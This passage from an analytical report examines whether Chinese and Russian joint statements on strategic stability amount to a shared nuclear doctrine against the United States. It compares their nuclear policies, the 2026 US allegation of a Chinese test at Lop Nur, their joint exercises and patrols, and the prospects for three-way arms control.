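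This may be changing. The Pentagon says China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, though no public evidence shows that they carry warheads. It also believes China wants to be able to fire as soon as its sensors confirm an attack, as Russia and the United States can. It says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion was told that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered it to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. The Chinese report on the exercise did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear or conventional. Launching on warning makes a force harder to destroy but leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

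In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that China might reach parity "within the next four or five years", according to Newsday. If he meant parity in warheads, that is very unlikely. China would have to add about 600 a year to match the American stockpile by 2031, and SIPRI's estimate of the Chinese stockpile rose by only 20 in 2025. The Pentagon itself projects that China will have a little over 1,000 warheads by 2030. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles, with about 475 to America's 400 and Russia's 324, but many of the Chinese silos may be empty.

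### When each would use nuclear weapons

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its defence ministry says the pledge holds "at any time and under any circumstances". In July 2024 China proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT conclude a treaty, or at least issue a political statement, on mutual no first use. It renewed the call in a white paper on arms control in November 2025, but none of the other four has accepted. The white paper changed little in Chinese policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*.

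Russia would have to rewrite its doctrine to accept China's proposal that the nuclear powers pledge not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. On 19 November 2024, four months after the proposal, Putin approved a new version of the doctrine with five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The table compares these conditions with China's own no-first-use pledge.

| Russia might use nuclear weapons if | Under China's pledge |
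|---|---|
| it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | allowed only against a nuclear attack, which China might be unable to tell from a conventional one |
| an enemy uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad | allowed only if the enemy used nuclear weapons |
| an enemy acts against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | ruled out unless the attack was nuclear |
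| an enemy attacks Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons and critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity | ruled out |
| it has reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border | ruled out unless the attack was nuclear |

The 2020 doctrine had four conditions for nuclear use, none of them about mass air attacks. It allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if "the very existence of the state" was in danger. The newer threshold, a critical threat to territorial integrity, is lower, and it is vague because Russia claims Ukrainian regions that it does not fully control. Kristensen and colleagues think it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans. They think Moscow's nuclear signals are mainly meant to keep the United States and NATO from intervening in the war.

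Russia does not have to act when a condition seems to apply. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones and hit several bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles, and Russia answered with conventional weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia had about 60 such bombers left after the year's attacks, down from 67. Russia could still retaliate as before with nearly 1,600 warheads on missiles, so the attack did not meet the third condition, even though it hit nuclear forces. It did not fit the condition on mass air attacks either, because Ukraine had smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from lorries there.

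China's no-first-use pledge is impossible to verify. The best evidence for it used to be that China kept its warheads and missiles apart, which a country planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to do. That evidence will weaken if China starts to arm the missiles in its silos. Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hits its nuclear forces, which is close to Russia's third condition. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule.

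Still, Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the Chinese government has departed from its no-first-use pledge. A country that expects to do well with conventional weapons has little reason to start a nuclear exchange, and China has spent heavily on its conventional forces. Moscow's record fits this reasoning. The Soviet Union promised no first use in 1982, when its conventional forces were strong, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993, when its forces were weak.

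### Parity or retaliation

In their own statements, Russian officials usually treat strategic stability as a balance they can negotiate with the United States. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov has called for a new "security equation" that would cover all offensive and defensive weapons, nuclear or conventional, that can achieve strategic aims. When New START expired, Russian officials likewise said they would keep to its limits of 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

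Russia does not strictly need parity to deter an attack. In the worked example on missile defence, about 145 Russian warheads got through even after a first strike, and half as many would still be catastrophic for the United States. Parity also matters to Russia politically, because nuclear weapons are the main field where it still equals the United States. Kristensen and colleagues list national prestige among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation programme.

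Russian specialists differ on how much weapon numbers matter to strategic stability. Arbatov starts from the 1990 US–Soviet formula and negotiated limits. In a 2019 report for the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, Sergei Karaganov and Dmitry Suslov defined strategic stability as relations in which nuclear powers avoid any military clash with each other, because it could escalate. Two countries with very unequal arsenals could meet that definition.

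China has never had nuclear parity with the United States, and its strategy has not depended on it. Two American scholars, Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, described China's aim in 2010 as "assured retaliation", meaning a second-strike capability that does not require matching the enemy's numbers. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist, argued in 2013 that China had in practice relied on a weaker deterrent, an attacker's doubt about whether it had found every Chinese missile. If Wu is right, secrecy gave China some of the deterrence that Russia gets from the size of its arsenal.

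China distrusts numerical limits partly because accepting one would require it to disclose how many weapons it has and probably where they are, which would make them easier to attack. This argument is weaker now that satellite images show 320 silos, although outsiders still cannot tell which silos contain missiles.

A warhead limit that would suit both China and the United States is also hard to find. A freeze at present levels would lock in an American stockpile advantage of about six to one. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China deploy about 45 times as many as SIPRI estimates it does now, which Washington would be unlikely to welcome. In its white paper, China repeated its long-standing view that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts. It does not object to limits on those countries, and Bogusz and Rodkiewicz report that it endorsed a freeze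 of the New START ceilings in May 2026.

Chinese officials also talk about balance, but they don't mean equal numbers. In October 2016 Wang told the UN that countries should pursue nuclear disarmament step by step, with "undiminished security for all", and that all should adopt no first use. The specialist Ji Zhiye (2021) went further in *China and Russia Work Tirelessly to Maintain Global Strategic Stability*, an essay on the 2019 statement. Ji argued that "mutually assured destruction" no longer had a realistic basis, because powers with both missiles and missile defences might be tempted to strike first. Powers without such defences therefore had to pursue "a new strategic balance of power".

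Ji's argument supports a larger Chinese arsenal, though he did not call for one. China began building its three silo fields in March 2020, nine months after the 2019 statement. Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, offered a more political explanation in 2024. He argued that Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a way to make Washington respect China and accept its rise, and that they have not worked out in detail what the extra weapons would do in a war. If he is right, the broad concept of stability explains the build-up as much as the narrow one does.

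One clause of the 2016 definition probably came from China. China's defence ministry says the country keeps its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security", and in 2016 Xi and Putin applied almost the same words to the military capabilities of all states. Russia's doctrine refers instead to a level "sufficient" for deterrence. China has never said how large its minimum is, and it has kept this wording while roughly doubling its stockpile in five years.

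### The 1994 pledge

In September 1994 Jiang Zemin and Boris Yeltsin promised that China and Russia would not be the first to use nuclear weapons against each other, or aim strategic missiles at each other. Russia had dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge ten months earlier, so it was making an exception for China. The two countries made both promises legally binding in their 2001 friendship treaty, which they extended for another five years in May 2026.

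China and Russia's promise not to target each other with nuclear missiles means little in practice, because missile crews can restore targets within minutes and the other side has no way to check. Russia and the United States made a similar arrangement in January 1994, as did China and the United States in 1998, and neither arrangement kept relations from deteriorating later. Their promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other is more unusual, and China has never obtained one from the United States. The promise is also a considerable change from 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border.

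The pledge did not end all suspicion. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014, which included exercises simulating Russia's use of tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Chinese invasion. The 2001 treaty was in force throughout those years. The Kremlin doubted that the files were genuine. If they are, Russian planners did not rely on the pledge, at least before Moscow's break with the West in 2014, although armies do plan for wars that their governments consider very unlikely.

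Since then Russia has helped China's nuclear industry, which suggests it is not very worried. By December 2022 its state company Rosatom had delivered the first load of fuel for a new type of reactor at Xiapu in south-eastern China. By some estimates, the two reactors planned there could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at four kilograms each. China insists that the reactors are for civilian use, and some experts point out that they are a very inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons.

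Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that "one part of Russia" likes the Chinese build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. But a Chinese missile that can reach Washington can also reach Moscow, so Russia's calm about the build-up depends on good relations with Beijing. China and Russia judge each other's weapons by their political relationship, largely in line with the broad concept of strategic stability, but they judge American weapons mainly by what those weapons could do.

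### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It has not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, have not done so. Xi and Putin defended the treaty together in 2019, but the two countries have since treated it differently.

Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, with the stated aim of mirroring the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia, the United States and China now have the same legal status under the treaty. Russian officials said that Russia would not test unless the United States did, although in September 2024 the head of the test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya called it "fully ready". On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States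 would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia's defence minister then advised preparing immediately for full-scale tests. The Arms Control Association, citing CNN, noted that Trump's energy secretary and the head of the US nuclear weapons agency did not think American tests were feasible.

China has kept its formal position on nuclear testing. It has observed a moratorium since July 1996, and China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the thirtieth anniversary by praising the country's restraint and reliability. In its 2025 white paper, China again supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it has not ratified.

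The US government believes that China has broken the moratorium. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford 2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese military tried to conceal its tests because it knew that they violated its commitments.

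Yeaw released some of the evidence later that month. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw called it "a probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signal did not look like mining.

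By a common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to only about five tons of explosive. But a country can muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. The same reading could therefore come from an explosion of more than 300 tons. The United States is still working on how to recognise such tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment that imitated one with ordinary explosives.

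Independent experts have not confirmed the American claim. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network found two small seismic events near Lop Nur on that date but could not determine their cause with confidence. Both were far weaker than the 500-ton explosions the network can reliably identify. The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR did not rule out a small earthquake. Satellite images show at least one new tunnel, drilling rigs and about a dozen new buildings at Lop Nur, which Kristensen and colleagues regard as significant but not as proof of planned tests. A separate satellite study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies neither supported nor disproved the allegation, according to International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

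China denies the allegations. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, rejected what he called "false narratives" and blamed the United States for the arms race, Japan Today reported. *Washington accusations condemned by Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry calling the allegations "unfounded, evasive, and utterly unjustifiable". Some American experts were sceptical even before DiNanno spoke. Asia Times (2026) cites an October 2025 statement in which Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association called earlier US claims about very small Russian and Chinese tests "unsubstantiated and highly debatable". They wrote this before Yeaw released the seismic data, but one ambiguous signal does little to answer their criticism.

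China would have a motive for testing. It has carried out 45 known nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so it has less data for designing new warheads. The Pentagon thinks China probably wants weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, although China might be able to adapt a warhead it has already tested. A secret test in 2020 is possible but unproven on the public evidence, and the United States may have intelligence it has not released.

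The treaty provides for inspections that could help settle such a dispute, but only once it is in force. Meanwhile, Chinese and American officials have met quietly to discuss the allegation, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Washington was also pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Visits to Lop Nur could reveal more than distant seismic stations can, but China would have to give up some of the secrecy that has long protected its nuclear forces.

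## Are the statements a shared doctrine against the United States?

The statements are not a shared doctrine against the United States, judging by what China and Russia have agreed to do together. The two countries have a common list of complaints about the United States, but there is no public sign that they plan their nuclear forces together or that either has given up much for the sake of the other's deterrent. The differences between their nuclear policies are weaker evidence, because NATO has a common doctrine even though only some of its members have nuclear weapons.

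### What a doctrine would require

A military doctrine describes a danger and sets out how the armed forces should prepare for it. NATO's members adopted such a doctrine, flexible response, in 1967. They would meet a Soviet attack with conventional forces if they could and threaten nuclear escalation if they could not. The allies had to pay for the conventional forces, their defence ministers agreed guidelines for using nuclear weapons, and West Germany accepted that some of those weapons might explode on its territory.

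By this standard, a shared Chinese and Russian doctrine would have five features:

- a common definition of strategic stability
- a common list of threats
- agreed consequences for each country's forces
- commitments to each other
- costs that one country accepts for the other's sake

Officials can write a definition and a list of threats into a joint statement without changing anything else. Forces, commitments and sacrifices are harder to fake, so they should count for more as evidence of a shared doctrine.

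The two governments clearly have a common list of threats. They also have a common definition on paper, although they no longer repeat it.

### How Beijing, Moscow and others read the texts

China and Russia present themselves as defenders of an older balance. In June 2019 Zhang called the disarmament treaties between Moscow and Washington an important part of the global security system, and described China and Russia as a "stability anchor". They have a point, since the ABM Treaty banned several of the weapons they now object to and Washington once accepted the reasoning behind it. But China never joined the system of limits it was defending, and Russia contributed to its collapse.

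The two governments also say that their relationship involves no alliance, no confrontation and no targeting of third countries, as their prime ministers repeated in a joint communiqué in October 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 declaration, in which Xi and Putin promised to coordinate against American policy. Goldstein (2026), in *Assessing the China-Russia quasi-alliance*, notes that the formula goes back to the 1990s and suggests that both governments use it to avoid provoking a stronger American reaction. If he is right, the formula is a fairly good guide to how far the two governments want to go, though a poor one to whom the texts are aimed at.

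Some American officials regard the statements as propaganda. The Washington Free Beacon's *China-Russia Joint Statement Reveals Disinformation on Strategic Arms* (2019) quotes an unnamed US intelligence official who described the 2019 statement as part of an information war and thought it was meant to distract attention from the two countries' own new nuclear weapons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a milder version of the charge in its *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026). It says the two countries increasingly synchronise their diplomacy, military activities and information campaigns. Its example is the 2025 statement, in which the two countries condemned Golden Dome for militarising space while developing anti-satellite weapons themselves.

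The omissions are real, and the statements plainly serve as propaganda, but disinformation is a poor explanation for the complaints. Russia's military doctrine listed missile defence, weapons in space and conventional precision weapons among the main dangers to the country in 2010, six years before the first joint statement. Because the doctrine tells Russia's own armed forces what to prepare for, the government probably believes these dangers are real.

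Other analysts think the two countries are forming a bloc. Johnson (2026), in *Strategic Eurasianism*, argues that the "no limits" declaration of February 2022 linked the war in Ukraine with Taiwan and set off coordination that is now hard to reverse. *The Sino-Russian partnership* (2026), from the Australian defence institute ASPI, describes the partnership as the core of an anti-Western alignment, and Bogusz and Rodkiewicz call it a de facto alliance. Much of these analysts' evidence is about trade, finance and diplomacy. The best military case comes from an older paper, the Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019), in which the Russian specialist Vasily Kashin argued that cooperation had reached a new level because it now extended to strategic weapons.

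A larger group of analysts sees parallel interests with firm limits. *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership* (Baev, 2026) finds that nuclear cooperation has not grown since the start of 2025 and may have shrunk. In a 2025 report for CEPA, an American think tank, Camilla Sørensen considers joint planning for the use of nuclear weapons unlikely. *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026) examines where Russian leaders see their interests diverging from China's. The US military's European Command paid for both this study and Baev's. An American command has an interest in finding disagreements between its rivals, though that does not make either study wrong.

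### Whose words are they?

The two governments have not published their drafts, so outsiders can only compare the statements with earlier documents. Several passages have recognisable predecessors.

| In the joint statements | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| 2016: military capabilities at the "minimum level" | China's description of its own nuclear forces |
| 2016: missile defence, conventional precision weapons and weapons in space as dangers | Russia's military doctrine of 2010, which names all three in one clause |
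| 2016: a convention against chemical and biological terrorism | Russia's proposal in Geneva in March 2016 |
| 2025: "comprehensive, integrated and sustainable security" | Xi's call in May 2014 for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" in Asia |
| 2025: the "interrelationship between strategic offensive arms and strategic defensive arms" | the preamble of New START, in the same words |
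| 2025: forces near borders, intermediate-range missiles, missile defence in space, nuclear weapons in non-nuclear countries | the list of dangers in Russia's nuclear deterrence policy of 2020 |

Russia seems to have supplied most of the military argument and China much of the political vocabulary. SIPRI (2022) found a similar difference between the two countries' own official documents. Russian doctrines refer constantly to the danger of an attack from space, while Chinese white papers mention it briefly and vaguely. The long passage on space in the 2025 statement reads much more like the Russian documents than the Chinese ones.

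PISM came to the opposite conclusion about the general summit declarations of 2022 to 2025. It counted words and found that the texts name China more often than Russia and rely heavily on Chinese phrases and initiatives, which it takes as a sign of Chinese dominance. The two findings are compatible, because the summit declarations also cover trade, technology and development, where China has more to offer. (How often a text names a country is also weak evidence of who wrote it.)

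It is harder to say who first wanted to widen the definition of strategic stability. According to ECFR's *China and Russia*, the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong considered the wider definition the most important part of the 2016 statement. It suits China's long-standing view that stability depends on political relations. But Russia's national security strategy of December 2015 had already put strategic stability in the same chapter as its partnerships with China and India, so the drafters could have taken the broader usage from either country.

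This division of labour looks more like two governments combining their concerns than one theory they worked out together. Even so, by signing the 2025 text, China endorsed a principle from treaties it never joined, and it may find that principle awkward if another country applies it to Chinese missile defences.

### Missile defence exercises and early warning

The joint missile defence exercises are the closest link between the statements and military practice. China and Russia held the first, a computer simulation for commanders and their staffs, in May 2016, a month before the first statement. Lieutenant General Viktor Poznikhir of the Russian General Staff said that the two sides had practised against missile strikes by a simulated enemy with "missile defense systems near our borders", according to Interfax (2016). The simulated enemy thus had both missiles and missile defences, much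 the same combination that the two governments would describe in 2025. Poznikhir also said that Russian and Chinese experts agreed on the real target of the American missile defences.

The Diplomat (2017) reports that China and Russia held a second simulation in Beijing in December 2017, which included planning for joint missile defence operations. The United States, Japan and South Korea were holding a missile defence exercise at the same time. *China, Russia send message to North Korea with anti-missile drills in Beijing* (Huang, 2017) cites analysts who saw the China–Russia simulation as partly a response to North Korea.

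Sørensen explains that in these exercises each side contributed its long-range air defence missiles, such as the Russian S-300 and S-400 and the Chinese HQ-9, and together they defended a common area. To do this they had to share some information about missile launches and warning systems and show each other how their command networks operate, which requires a fair amount of trust. But these missiles are designed against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, and could not stop an intercontinental missile. The exercises show that the two staffs have thought about defending territory together, but outsiders cannot learn from them how either country would use its nuclear weapons.

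The timing also suggests the exercises were not a priority. In 2019 observers expected a third one soon, but it took place only in December 2025, eight years after the second. According to Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025), the two countries held talks on missile defence and strategic stability the month before.

Russia's help with early warning, the detection of missiles soon after launch, is potentially much more important. At a conference in Sochi on 3 October 2019, Putin disclosed that Russia was helping China build a warning system. He said it would "dramatically increase China's defense capability" because only Russia and the United States had such systems, according to Bloomberg's *Putin Says Russia Is Helping China Build Missile Warning System*. He also called the relationship allied, MEMRI notes, but denied wanting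 to create new blocs.

How much Russia helped is unclear. Dmitry Stefanovich, a missile specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote soon afterwards that the help was probably limited to consultancy. The Russian company Vympel had confirmed that it was working on simulations, and he thought any deliveries would most likely be radar parts. Baev, writing more than six years later, sees no result. The large radars China is building do not resemble Russia's Voronezh radars, and China has concentrated on satellites, where it is now well ahead of Russia. China has about 1,300 satellites of all kinds in orbit, and Russia has about 300.

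Kashin identified sharing warning data as the most important step. American missiles flying over the Arctic would pass Russian radars before they reached Chinese ones, and stations in southern China could detect missiles approaching Russia from that direction. He compared such sharing to what the United States does for allies such as Britain and France. There is no public evidence that China and Russia have begun sharing this data. China needs it less now that it has its own warning satellites, though radar data would still help confirm that an alarm was real. Using Russian data to decide on a nuclear launch would also require a Chinese leader to trust Moscow.

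The early-warning project shows that Russia was willing to help China protect its second-strike capability, and it may have helped China move towards launching on warning. It does not show that the two countries have agreed on when either would launch. They have notified each other of some missile launches since 2010, but Russia has had a similar arrangement with the United States since 1988, so the notifications are better evidence of caution than of joint planning.

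### Bombers and warships

Chinese and Russian bombers have flown joint patrols since July 2019. The eleventh took place on 27 June 2026 over the Sea of Japan, the East China Sea and the western Pacific, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, Russian militaries conduct 11th joint strategic air patrol* (2026). Satam (2026) reports in The Aviationist that Russian Tu-95 and Chinese H-6 bombers flew for six hours with fighter escorts from both countries. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *China, Russia conduct 11th joint strategic air patrol* (2026) stressed that electronic warfare and refuelling aircraft also took part, which made the patrol more like a combat formation.

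The patrols have also become more ambitious. In July 2024 the bombers flew near Alaska, and Chinese bombers operated from a Russian air base for the first time. Goldstein points out that using Russian bases could extend the Chinese bombers' reach in a war with the United States. In December 2025 two Tu-95s and two H-6s flew together over the Pacific during a dispute between China and Japan. Japan's defence minister called the flight "clearly a show of force against our country", according to *China Military Digest* (2025), published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

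The patrols are weak evidence of nuclear cooperation, although people often see them as a sign of it because these types of bomber can carry nuclear weapons. To plan a nuclear attack together, the two countries would have to divide up the targets, make sure that one side's explosions did not destroy the other's missiles or aircraft, and agree on who could give the order. Such planning does not require joint flights, and the flights do not show that it is happening. Baev suggests that Russia takes part to prove that its bombers can still operate after the losses of June 2025, and that China wants to show that its modernised H-6 performs well. Russia's most modern bomber, the Tu-160, has never joined the patrols.

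The two navies have exercised together every year since 2012 and have carried out joint patrols since October 2021. In July 2026 they held the Joint Sea-2026 exercise and then began another patrol. China's defence ministry said both were part of an annual plan and unrelated to current events, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia military cooperation important to uphold peace, stability* (2026). The US commission counts at least 119 joint exercises of all kinds involving the two countries between 2003 and April 2026, but finds that their forces have difficulty operating together. Goldstein notes that their largest naval exercise involved 15 warships, while major American-led ones often involve 40 or 50.

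Anti-submarine practice, which was part of the July 2026 operations, has the most plausible link to nuclear deterrence. American attack submarines would try to follow Chinese and Russian missile submarines, so if the two navies could hunt the American submarines together, both deterrents could be safer. But the same skills are useful in any naval war, and neither country has any known arrangement to protect the other's missile submarines. The commission also mentions reports that Russia is helping with China's next missile submarine, the Type 096. If the reports are accurate, Russia is contributing directly to China's second-strike capability, which would matter more than joint patrols.

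In September 2025 Belarusian and Russian forces practised launching tactical nuclear weapons together, according to Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. China and Russia have done nothing similar in public. Both are very secretive about nuclear weapons, as Baev acknowledges, so they may be cooperating without showing it. But if they were planning together to deter the United States, they would have a reason to let Washington know.

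### What they have promised, and what it has cost

The statements make only modest promises. In the 2025 statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments said they would coordinate their approaches and deepen "practical cooperation" on strategic stability, but did not say what the cooperation would consist of. Their 2001 friendship treaty requires them to consult if either believes it faces a threat of aggression, but does not require them to fight. China has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, and Russia signed one in June 2024, but China and Russia have not wanted such a treaty with each other.

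The two countries' nuclear forces show little sign of a common plan either. Baev and Sørensen find no evidence that China and Russia develop nuclear warheads or delivery systems together. China is designing its next bomber on its own. Sørensen thinks American decisions influence China's nuclear forces far more than anything Russia does. Both countries are preparing to get past American defences, but they would have good reason to do that even without the joint statements.

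Russia's help with China's early warning system is the best candidate for a sacrifice. Duchatel, in *How China is relying on Russia to achieve 'strategic stability'*, asked at the time whether Russia might be weakening its own nuclear superiority over China. Kashin answered that Russia would lose almost nothing. In a conflict with China, it would worry mainly about Chinese ground troops and shorter-range missiles, while a Chinese warning system would mostly create difficulties for the United States. His argument is convincing as long as Russia has no plans to disarm China, but it also means that Russia gave up little by helping.

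China gives up even less by supporting Russia. In May 2026 it endorsed a freeze at the New START limits, which would restrict the United States and Russia but leave China free to catch up. When the two countries' interests have differed, each has usually followed its own. China affirmed its commitment to the test ban after Russia said it was ready to resume testing, and it abstained in 2024 when Russia vetoed a UN resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. Sørensen writes that Xi directly warned Putin in March 2023 not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

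Russia may have made a less visible sacrifice for China. The United States has long wanted China in nuclear talks, and Moscow could have offered to press Beijing to join in return for a better deal of its own. Instead, it has said that it respects China's position. But Russia may also have doubted that pressure would work, and it depends too heavily on Chinese trade to risk a quarrel.

### Would the war in Ukraine explain it?

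Closer military cooperation can have causes other than a shared idea of strategic stability. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the West imposed sanctions, Moscow became more willing to sell China advanced weapons such as the S-400 and the Su-35 fighter. According to Kashin, Russia also proposed the two countries' three-year plan for military cooperation in 2017, and China became keener only in 2018, when its trade war with the United States began. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it far more dependent on China.

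China's motives also seem to have been fairly practical. In July 2025 its foreign minister reportedly told the European Union's top diplomat that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States would then turn its full attention to China. This reasoning does not require a theory of nuclear stability.

The dates of the exercises offer a rough test. If the war is the main cause, cooperation should have increased from 2022. Bomber patrols did increase, from one a year between 2019 and 2021 to two a year between 2022 and 2024. The missile defence exercises fit the other explanation better. The two countries held none in the first three years of the full-scale war and resumed them just over ten months after Trump ordered work on Golden Dome. These few cases prove little, but they suggest that the war explains most of the growth in cooperation and that missile defence is a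 separate concern with its own history.

The war in Ukraine probably explains why China and Russia now repeat their objections to missile defence and alliances more often and in harsher language. It cannot explain the objections themselves, because they were already making them together in 2000. Lozinskaya (2026) reports that at the May 2026 summit Xi and Putin condemned Golden Dome and promised more joint exercises and patrols, but China still would not agree to a gas pipeline that Russia badly wanted.

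The statements are therefore best understood as a joint diplomatic position against several American policies. Both governments are serious about this position and have long kept to it, but it does not govern how either builds its nuclear forces or would use them.

Evidence of joint nuclear planning would overturn this conclusion, such as a permanent exchange of early-warning data, a Chinese role in Russia's annual strategic nuclear exercise, or an agreement on what one country would do if the other came under nuclear attack. A shared negotiating position would also overturn it if holding that position required one side to give something up. For example, Russia might refuse limits it wanted with Washington because they left out missile defences that worried only China, or China might accept a cap on its own intermediate-range missiles to get American ones out of Europe. If Russia signed an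 agreement that did nothing about Golden Dome, even the joint diplomatic position would look much weaker.

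## What idea of stability could a three-way nuclear agreement use?

China, Russia and the United States could agree on practical steps against accidental nuclear war without sharing any idea of strategic stability. To limit weapons, they would first have to decide which weapons threaten stability. A middle concept, which adds missile defences, space weapons and conventional counterforce to the narrow concept, has the best chance of getting China and Russia to take part. But the United States would have to accept limits on its missile defences, which it currently refuses. As of early December 2026, the three countries have not begun to negotiate limits.

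### What ended with New START

New START capped Russia's and the United States' deployed weapons, required them to exchange data twice a year, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the data exchange ended after Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. By the time the treaty and its legal limits expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had already lost most of their means of checking each other.

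New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned him down, as Daryl Kimball recounts in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

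The United States had some reason to refuse a voluntary arrangement to keep the 2010 ceilings. Negotiators had set them when China had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, and without inspections nobody could have fully verified Russia's compliance. But the United States could have left the arrangement at any time, so by refusing, it lost some predictability for very little added freedom.

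### Who wants three-way talks

Trump has said since his first term that he wants "denuclearization" talks with Russia and China. On 29 April 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state, said that Washington had given both countries detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed. In November Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, said that a framework agreement among the three countries was possible in future, according to the Russian outlet Lenta.ru (2026).

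China rejects three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has traditionally said that those two countries must make deep cuts before it will join them in arms control. In the May 2026 China–Russia statement, as translated by Friends of Socialist China, Russia "respects" this position and China welcomes Russia's proposal to keep the New START limits. Both the position and the proposal leave Chinese weapons out.

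Russia prefers to deal with the United States alone. In June 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly bilaterally, but that a full dialogue would require a change in US policy towards Russia, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reports. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov again described arms control as a matter for Russia and the United States, according to a headline from the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Russian officials have also long argued that if talks include China, they should include Britain and France as well. The United States is therefore the only one of the three pressing for three-way limits.

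### Two uses of the phrase in one week

After Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced that the two presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Wang did not mention nuclear arms control, although Trump told reporters that he had raised it and got "a very positive response". The White House used almost the same phrase as Wang in a fact sheet on 17 May. Davenport thinks the phrase is as much about politics and economics as the military balance.

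Chinese officials have said more about what they mean by stability. Lee explains in *China 5*, a briefing from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, that they want to move beyond a Cold War idea of stability based on rivalry and mutually assured destruction. They stress shared interests, fewer sudden swings in relations and avoiding war. This is close to the political side of the 2016 definition, without the military side.

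On 20 May Xi signed the joint statement with Putin that criticised Golden Dome, American missiles abroad and the US attitude to New START. Xi had used "strategic stability" with Trump to describe the relationship he wanted, but with Putin he used it as a standard that the United States was failing to meet. The two uses are compatible because, under the broad concept, stability depends on how states behave towards each other. The White House made it harder to insist that strategic stability concerns only nuclear weapons when it repeated the Chinese phrase.

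### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

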